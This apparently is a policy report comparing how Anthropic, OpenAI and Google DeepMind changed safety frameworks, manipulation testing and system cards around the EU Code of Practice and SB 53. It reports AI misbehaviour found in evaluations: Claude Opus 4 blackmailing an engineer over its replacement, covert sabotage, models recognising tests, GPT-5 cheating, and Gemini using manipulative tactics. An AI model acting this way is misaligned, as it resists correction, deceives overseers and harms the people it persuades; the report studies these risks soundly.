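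Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified the research threshold and stated that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports.

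### Did voluntary promises loosen as legal ones arrived?

Anthropic loosened its safety framework within three months. The case that the EU law caused the loosening is much weaker. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to relax some promises before the EU duties took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It would do so only if overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders.

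The old promises were also less absolute than many people believed. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, and say they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. The blogger thezvi took the change more seriously. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their own policies, without adding Risk Reports in return.

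The law may still have affected which promises companies put in which document. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that the Code imposes similar obligations on signatories. A company that used its voluntary policy as its legal framework would risk making every ambitious promise in it enforceable. Keeping two documents reduces that risk. It also lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy than the law requires, which is the reason Anthropic and OpenAI give for the split. The GovAI commentary argues that the split was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision not to copy it.

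Readers now have to consult both documents to learn what a company has promised. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks. It also no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all three as part of its legal commitments, so someone who read only the voluntary policy would wrongly conclude that the company had stopped addressing them. This is the best example in either company's documents of a legal requirement keeping a subject covered after a voluntary policy dropped it. It can't be attributed to the EU rules alone, because SB 53 also covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

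It is less clear whether the law preserves anything like the old promise to pause. Measure 4.2 of the Code requires signatories to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic's new voluntary policy allows the company, with approval from its board and the Trust, to proceed despite high absolute risk, partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar dangers. The two could conflict. Each signatory sets its own limit, so whether they do would depend on how Anthropic's confidential framework defines an acceptable risk and on whether the AI Office accepted that definition.

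The law may also have influenced Anthropic's Risk Reports. Williams and Freund observe that the reports seem broadly consistent with what developers must tell regulators under SB 53 and the Code. If Anthropic has to do much of this analysis for regulators anyway, publishing a version of it takes less work. The EU rules would then be a partial cause of greater public transparency, though Anthropic has not given this as its reason for publishing.

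### Google DeepMind's single framework

Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began. According to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), the new version covers more risks, including harmful manipulation, and refines how the company assesses them. It also adds further protocols for misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had already covered misalignment in an exploratory way.

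Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April 2026. It cites no law as its basis, but several passages closely resemble the EU texts. Its definition of a frontier model uses the AI Act's phrases "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities". Google will review the framework at least once a year. It will do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it has been "materially undermined", which is nearly the same test as the Code's.

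The strongest resemblance is in security. Earlier versions recommended RAND Security Level 2 for models with dangerous capabilities in CBRN, cyber offence or manipulation. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The Code requires signatories to defend against at least these two groups. The new measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but does not specify how strong an attacker they must resist. The EU rules therefore explain this change better than the California law does, though Google may have had its own reasons to worry about insiders.

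Google also began to address some risks at lower levels of capability. Its framework had centred on Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 adds two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a CBRN attack causing harm on that scale. It reaches the second if its situational awareness and ability to get round basic oversight mean that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

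Google's change responds more directly to lower levels of harm than OpenAI's, because Google added new thresholds while OpenAI mostly kept its old ones under a lower severity line. But Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The GovAI commentary criticises this gap and calls the definition of the second tracked level vague. It also finds the new governance section thin, since the section does not identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

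The framework leaves Google considerable freedom elsewhere. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if its protections match those on similar models from other companies. It may also consider what rival models already make possible when it judges whether a release adds risk. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. As a signatory, it owes the regulator more than its public framework states, because it must give the AI Office a Model Report for every covered model, whether or not the model is that dangerous.

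### Other signatories, and what remains weak

Microsoft and Amazon had published policies before August 2025. In its December 2025 edition, METR counted the same twelve companies with published policies as it had in March, so the Code's first months had not led any other company to publish one. Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, was still not on the list. Mistral may have a framework it hasn't published, since the Code doesn't always require a public summary, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether signing changed its practice.

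*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies around the same time and gives a useful baseline. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Measures against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped and often only described future research.

The 2026 documents improve most on loss of control. OpenAI now has tiers for deception and evasion, Google has a level that triggers regular assessments, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has a new category for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems. Both the Code and SB 53 cover this risk, and models were becoming better at working on their own, so any of the three could explain the improvement. The documents show much less progress on risk tolerance. OpenAI still relies on "acceptable levels" and Google on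 "severe" harm, terms that leave the decision largely to the company's judgement.

The same assessment found that, without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. OpenAI now commits to publishing material changes to its compliance framework, with justifications, within 30 days, which is also the deadline under SB 53. Anthropic publishes a log of each revision to its voluntary policy. Google lists its changes but gives few reasons for them.

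The table lists the main documents published between December 2025 and May 2026.

| Developer | Document | Date | Law cited | Main new commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | SB 53, and "other regulatory requirements" | A framework for legal duties, separate from the voluntary policy |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | SB 53, only to explain that a separate document addresses it | Risk Reports every three to six months and a public safety roadmap |
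| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None | Earlier thresholds for two kinds of risk, and stronger recommended security |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None in the announcement | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | SB 53, the AI Act and the Code | Oversight by the Irish board, and a yearly assessment with a remediation plan for breaches of the Code |

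## Did the code lead developers to assess harmful manipulation?

The EU's influence should be easier to detect for harmful manipulation than for the other three specified systemic risks. In August 2025, no signatory of the safety chapter tracked harmful manipulation in a published safety policy. The Code, unlike California's SB 53, requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess it.

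The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts harm above its casualty and damage thresholds as a catastrophic risk only if it arises from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. A model that defrauded people on its own might therefore qualify if the losses were large enough. A government's use of a chatbot to sway a foreign election would not qualify, so California's law can't be the reason a developer lists that sort of manipulation in a compliance document.

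The Code covers election interference, but in little detail. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the mention of harmful manipulation but called the wording "too vague" to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. Developers write their own risk scenarios, so vague wording lets them decide much of what those scenarios contain.

### OpenAI dropped persuasion, then listed manipulation

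The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Similar frameworks at other companies had never included persuasion when OpenAI removed it in April 2025, a change the blogger thezvi regretted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets five criteria for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. Severity is likely one of them, because OpenAI measured it in deaths, injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election could do great harm without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss. Propaganda may also fail the last criterion, because it tends to work slowly and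 other people can rebut it.

OpenAI also left persuasion out of its second group of risks, which is for subjects that need more research before it can track them. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of digital content. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

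Thirteen months later, OpenAI included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. Its definition uses the Code's phrase "strategic distortion of human behaviour" but leaves out "or beliefs". OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code also covers manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions, such as ministers or heads of banks, but OpenAI gives no example of that kind.

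Listing manipulation as a risk commits OpenAI to little. OpenAI says it is in the "early stages of developing an approach" to assessing manipulation, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It writes that many manipulation risks "are best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating models beforehand. Four pages later, it writes that they "may be best addressed" this way. OpenAI also warns that its manipulation tier "may be substantially changed over time", but the framework doesn't contain one. Six weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had given almost the same warning about a threshold that it had defined.

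The Code requires measurable tiers, so the public document falls short of it on this risk. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more in its confidential version, but if it had a finished method, it would have little reason to call its approach exploratory in public. The start of enforcement in August 2026 doesn't seem to have prompted a quick revision. ConductAtlas tracks changes to companies' terms, and its *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists only formatting changes to the framework's web page on 10 September. It monitors the web page, so it could have missed a change made only to the PDF.

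### Anthropic's list grew by one risk

In its voluntary policy of May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic consulted experts and decided that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

Anthropic's announcement of 19 December 2025, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, also omits manipulation from its list of risks. A transparency page from Anthropic dated 23 July 2026 repeats that list almost word for word but adds "and harmful manipulation" after loss of control.

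Anthropic gives neither a date nor a reason for the change on that page. The change must have come between those two dates, and the later one is ten days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. Anthropic may have added manipulation to the framework in 2026, as EU enforcement approached. Or the framework may have covered it from the start, and Anthropic left it out of an announcement about a Californian law that doesn't require it. Both readings suggest that Anthropic included the risk because of the EU rules, but only in the first did it do so in 2026.

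Anthropic's other documents support this attribution, because they leave out manipulation where Anthropic chose the risks itself. Its voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal for new regulation in which Anthropic names four other catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development.

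Anthropic's approach to the risk is less clear. The company says its framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against each of the listed risks, which would go beyond OpenAI's public approach. It also says it studies election integrity separately and has outside experts test its models against its usage rules. That work may overlap with assessing manipulation, but the transparency page doesn't describe a manipulation test or give a result.

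### Google DeepMind set a threshold first

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, well before either competitor listed it. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the addition to the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people and does not mention the EU. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for the risk, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

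The research explanation is credible, because Google's researchers had published a classification of manipulative techniques in 2024, but it doesn't rule out EU influence on the timing. A company can research a risk without considering it in release decisions, and Google began considering manipulation in those decisions just after the Code had made the assessment compulsory for signatories.

In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind still calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. But it commits to assessing each new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, except for low-risk trials with small groups. This is much closer to the Code than OpenAI's approach. However, Google DeepMind doesn't define how large a shift in beliefs counts as "substantial", and it didn't give manipulation one of the lower warning levels that it introduced for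 weapons and loss of control.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Google has also published the tests behind this threshold. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Participants first gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups of roughly equal size:

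- One group read a set of cards that favoured one side and had no contact with the model.
- Another chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side, but the researchers told it not to deceive them or invent facts.
- The last group also chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, and here the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics.

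Afterwards the researchers asked participants for their views again and offered them ways to act on those views. In the policy studies, for example, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus (up to $3 in the United States) to a campaign group. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
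|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model strengthened existing views and reversed opposing ones more often | More people agreed to sign a petition; no significant difference in donations |
| Finance | Both versions did so more often, and the manipulative version strengthened views the most | More people staked a bonus on their strategy; no significant difference in requests for an adviser |
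| Health | The manipulative version reversed more views; the other version strengthened fewer views than the cards did | No significant difference |

The studies show that a conversation with the model could often change people's minds more than one-sided text could. They do not compare Gemini with a human persuader or an earlier model. The researchers also counted every change of mind, whether the model used fear or a sound argument to produce it, so the results measure persuasion in general as much as manipulation.

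To measure manipulation separately, the researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They had checked its judgements against human ratings. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy.

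Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that ran this test only on Americans could easily misjudge the risk elsewhere, including in the EU. Google ran none of the nine studies there.

Google published part of this work with Gemini 3 Pro's model card in 2025, then added the counts of tactics and the fuller results by subject and country in March 2026. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how Google tests its models for the risk, but does not state whether Gemini 3 Pro came close to the threshold. Google released the model, so it presumably judged that the model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. The studies do not indicate which, because they measured what the model could do when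 instructed to manipulate and did not test whether Google's safeguards would stop a user from giving such instructions.

### Testing before release or monitoring after it

There are some good arguments for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a steady supply of messages, and each message may look harmless. Someone who tests only the model sees just the messages, but investigators who can see how customers use it might notice a hundred accounts asking for versions of the same political post. OpenAI was already investigating this way before the Code existed.

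Google's results add to the case. If findings don't carry over from finance to health, or from Britain to India, a developer would need many studies to cover one model, and might replace the model before finishing them. Researchers also cannot ethically cause volunteers serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues had to use small losses as a proxy. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

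Developers could run cheaper tests without human participants by counting manipulative phrases in a model's output. But the policy results suggest that these counts poorly predict whether a model changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies increased persuasion more than personalisation or a larger model. A test that counted only appeals to guilt and fear would miss a model that persuades people with many selected facts.

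However, monitoring begins only after the public has access to the model, and it works only where the developer can observe use. A company that lets anyone download a model cannot watch what they do with it. A search for coordinated accounts will also miss a single conversation in which a model talks an official into a bad decision. Before release, a company could use a controlled experiment, but not monitoring, to find out whether its new model is more persuasive than the last one.

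The speed of the harm matters too. Google did not recommend stronger protection against theft for models at its manipulation threshold, arguing that harm of this kind develops more slowly and that society can defend itself. If that is right, monitors will often have time to react. Elections are an exception, because an operation needs to work only until the polls close.

The Code requires both an assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, so OpenAI's argument supports investing heavily in monitoring but is a weak reason to skip tests. The argument would be stronger if nobody had a usable test, but Google released the materials for its human studies in March 2026, two months before OpenAI published its framework. The AI Office could now cite those materials as evidence that evaluation is feasible, although OpenAI could answer that one company's method is not yet an accepted standard.

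The Commission and the companies were still working out how to identify manipulation scenarios. The Commission's taskforce of signatories spent part of its third meeting on this, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Without agreed scenarios, neither a developer nor the AI Office can easily show whether the developer's experiments measure the right thing.

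### Did practice change, or only the list of risks?

Public evidence shows that OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, but it shows little other change. The Code is very probably the cause of the addition. OpenAI had considered the risk and rejected it under its own criteria, then included it in a document written for regulators, when California's law gave it no reason to. By its own account, OpenAI still had no settled way to assess manipulation ten months after the duty began. It was already monitoring for influence operations before the Code.

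Anthropic's list changed as well, and the Code is again the likeliest reason. Whether its testing changed is an open question.

Google went from studying manipulation to testing a flagship model for it with thousands of people and linking the tests to a threshold in its framework. This is the most substantial development of the three, but the hardest to credit to the Code, because Google had a research programme on the subject before the Code existed. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Code mainly to explain why they depart from its focus on harmful outcomes. They count an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm even if it fails, partly because a model's behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe before release. Google probably did not get the idea for this work from the Code, but the Code may have given it a reason to move the work into its release process sooner.

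Signing the Code did not lead every developer even to add harmful manipulation to its list of risks. xAI signed the safety chapter, but its August 2025 framework grouped risks under malicious use and loss of control. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework, the closest entry to manipulation is a model's tendency to deceive its users.

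## What do system cards show about changes in testing and safeguards?

System cards are closer to evidence of practice than safety frameworks are, because they report what a developer did with one model rather than what it intends to do. When a new card differs from an old one, the developer may have run a test for the first time, published a test it had been running privately, or only changed its wording. Running a new test is a change in practice, while publishing an existing one informs outsiders without making the model safer.

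Anthropic's system cards allow the fullest comparison, between Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). OpenAI's cards for o3 (April 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) allow a more limited one. The Google comparison ends with Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can't show what Google changed as enforcement approached. Mistral AI is left out for lack of a matching pair of cards, which isn't evidence about its testing.

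### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 compared

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages long and came out seven weeks before the Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers many of the same topics. The table also uses separate reports from Anthropic for weight security and the overall risk argument.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Kind of change |
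|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | CBRN weapons, automated AI research, cyber offence, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, cyber offence, misalignment, covert influence campaigns | One new test |
| Drawing out full capability | Versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals | A similar version, at least in the influence test | No clear change |
| Open-ended testing | Anthropic's first broad alignment assessment | Automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios; longer tasks, impossible tasks and cases modelled on real incidents | New tests |
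| Outside evaluators | Apollo Research, on an early version; British and American government institutes | METR, with 10 business days of access; Frontier Design | Different evaluators, no clear increase |
| Strength of safeguards | Tests with jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | The same kinds of test, plus a search for critical jailbreaks | Older tests extended |
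| Security of weights | ASL-3 standard, described in a separate report | Described in the August 2026 Risk Report | Mainly reporting |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | ASL-3 protections in place; next threshold ruled out | Model can't do what the next biological threshold describes; misalignment risk "low" | New published argument |
| What would overturn that | Evidence that the model had reached the next threshold | Also four stated weaknesses in the argument about misalignment | New published argument |
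| Monitoring and filters after release | Strengthened filters for CBRN weapons | Strengthened filters for biology and cyber offence | Wider safeguards |
| The Code | Not yet published | Risk tests refer to the Frontier Compliance Framework | New wording |

The biology row changed mostly because the models changed. In 2025 Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Volunteers with only internet access scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training acquire such weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

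By September 2026, Anthropic had settled on treating Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. The open question was whether the model could also help create new ones, which would be CB-2. Anthropic decided that it could not, because Opus 5.5 did only modestly better or worse than the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. A company with no legal duties would probably also have moved on to the harder question of new weapons.

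Open-ended testing grew the most. The Opus 4 card included Anthropic's first broad assessment of whether a model might act against its developers' wishes. In one staged scenario, Opus 4 learned that engineers planned to replace it and tried to blackmail one of them in 84% of runs. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios for Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, tasks that can't be completed, and situations based on real incidents. These new tests extend a programme that Anthropic began before August 2025.

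Anthropic's influence test scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training scored higher than Claude Opus 5 and slightly lower than Mythos 5.1. The test fills part of a gap in Anthropic's other public documents, which list harmful manipulation as a risk but don't describe how the company tests for it.

Some results in the newer card are unflattering. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. In agentic security tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work most often. When a model refuses less often, safety depends more on the filters around it, so tests of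 those filters matter more than they did in 2025.

Anthropic reports that its cyber safeguards for Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1 and that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Citing the model's capabilities, it also set a temporarily wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests. In May 2025, its strengthened filters covered only CBRN weapons. The safeguards have since expanded to cyber offence, and Anthropic's explanation for this change doesn't involve the EU.

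Anthropic had also begun to release the same model with two levels of protection. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The Code lists opening access in stages as one method, though a company worried about cyberattacks has its own reasons to do it.

### A longer argument for why the risk is acceptable

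The Code requires a Model Report to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to state when that justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's public counterpart is its Risk Report. The Opus 5.5 system card refers readers to that report on misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic then argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. It is less confident that its controls would work if a model did have such severe hidden misalignment, judging them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

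The company then lists four ways in which the argument could fail:

- models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes;
- abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow;
- models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes;
- some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, where it is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The Opus 4 card gave outside readers no comparable account of how the whole argument might fail. The AI Office would want exactly this kind of account, but Anthropic did not first write one for that office. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the work as practice for possible future duties under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2025 report covered models then in use, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so some of its analysis concerns models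 released before the EU duties began.

In November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised similar sabotage reports for future, more capable models. About four days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models", which it said was the wording of the original commitment. The correction changed which models a reader would expect the reports to cover, but it didn't change any tests.

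System cards also have new wording that refers to the compliance framework. By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the company's risk tests as falling under both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Naming the second framework helps a regulator find the relevant tests, but it doesn't show that Anthropic added any, because the same biological evaluation can be used for both.

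A card's summary of risk can also go out of date quickly when the reasoning behind it is in another document. In late July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument resembles the Code's allowance for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report.

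### The OpenAI and Google pairs

OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that o3 did not reach its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence or AI self-improvement. Three outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, also tested the model. OpenAI tested a monitor meant to block dangerous biological requests. In a simulation based on about 1,000 hours of attempts to elicit dangerous biological information, the monitor stopped 98.7% of the risky conversations.

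OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyber offence, and that the company significantly strengthened its protections in response. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out this level of capability.

The alignment material has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward its answer. It also describes a honeypot evaluation, a test that offers the model an apparent chance to misbehave. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to training. The revision involved no new testing, but it improved the reporting, because a good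 score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model has trained on something close to the test.

Google had the weakest starting point of the three. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short one, about three weeks later. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published results under its Frontier Safety Framework, including the manipulation studies, and said that the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others had examined the model. But in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained that Google often named a test and said it had learned a lot without giving the result. He also found several cases of this in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5.

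Google therefore reported more than before, partly because it did new testing. The card can't show how much of the other newly reported work Google was already doing privately when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Biological filters that were switched off

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows why a system card may not be a reliable record of the safeguards in operation. Anthropic first released a model with strengthened biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker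 that Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. The search found little sign of misuse, but Anthropic had gone eleven months without a safeguard it believed was working, and it lowered its confidence in the verdict it had published in February.

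Nothing in the system cards from that period would have alerted a reader to the gap, which covers the releases of Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic described all three as having ASL-3 protections, which was presumably accurate for ordinary customers. Testing how well a filter resists attack doesn't show whether the filter is switched on everywhere, and none of the rows in the table above would have revealed the problem.

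Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August, twelve days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The timing is weak evidence of EU influence because Anthropic's own policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and the previous one had come out in February. But the disclosure shows that a periodic review of safeguards can reveal facts missing from release-day cards.

### What outside evaluators were able to examine

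METR provides the clearest public record of what independent testing involves, because it usually states at the top of each report what access it had and what control the developer had over publication.

| Date | What METR examined | Access | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with other material | Anthropic published a redacted report |
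| Late 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Non-public information under a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI had to approve it |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Remote access for 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and did neither |
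| November 2026 | Acceleration of AI research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |

Much of OpenAI's arrangement with METR predates the EU duties. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duties began. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

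For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) again received the model's raw reasoning and written answers to questions about key claims, along with a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual restrictions. The Code favours this kind of access because testers can't measure what a model knows if it refuses to answer. METR still struggled to interpret its main result, which depended heavily on how it handled the test runs.

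OpenAI's terms hardly changed. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR states that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and it uses the same sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated that the earlier model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 162 minutes (plausible range 75 to 350), and judged the model a low-risk step. There is no particular reason to doubt this judgment, but a developer that approves its evaluator's text could in principle block a less favorable one.

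METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half the 20 that the Code suggests for most evaluations. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the figure is guidance and METR was not the only evaluator, but it is hard to present as an improvement on earlier practice. METR was unpaid and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

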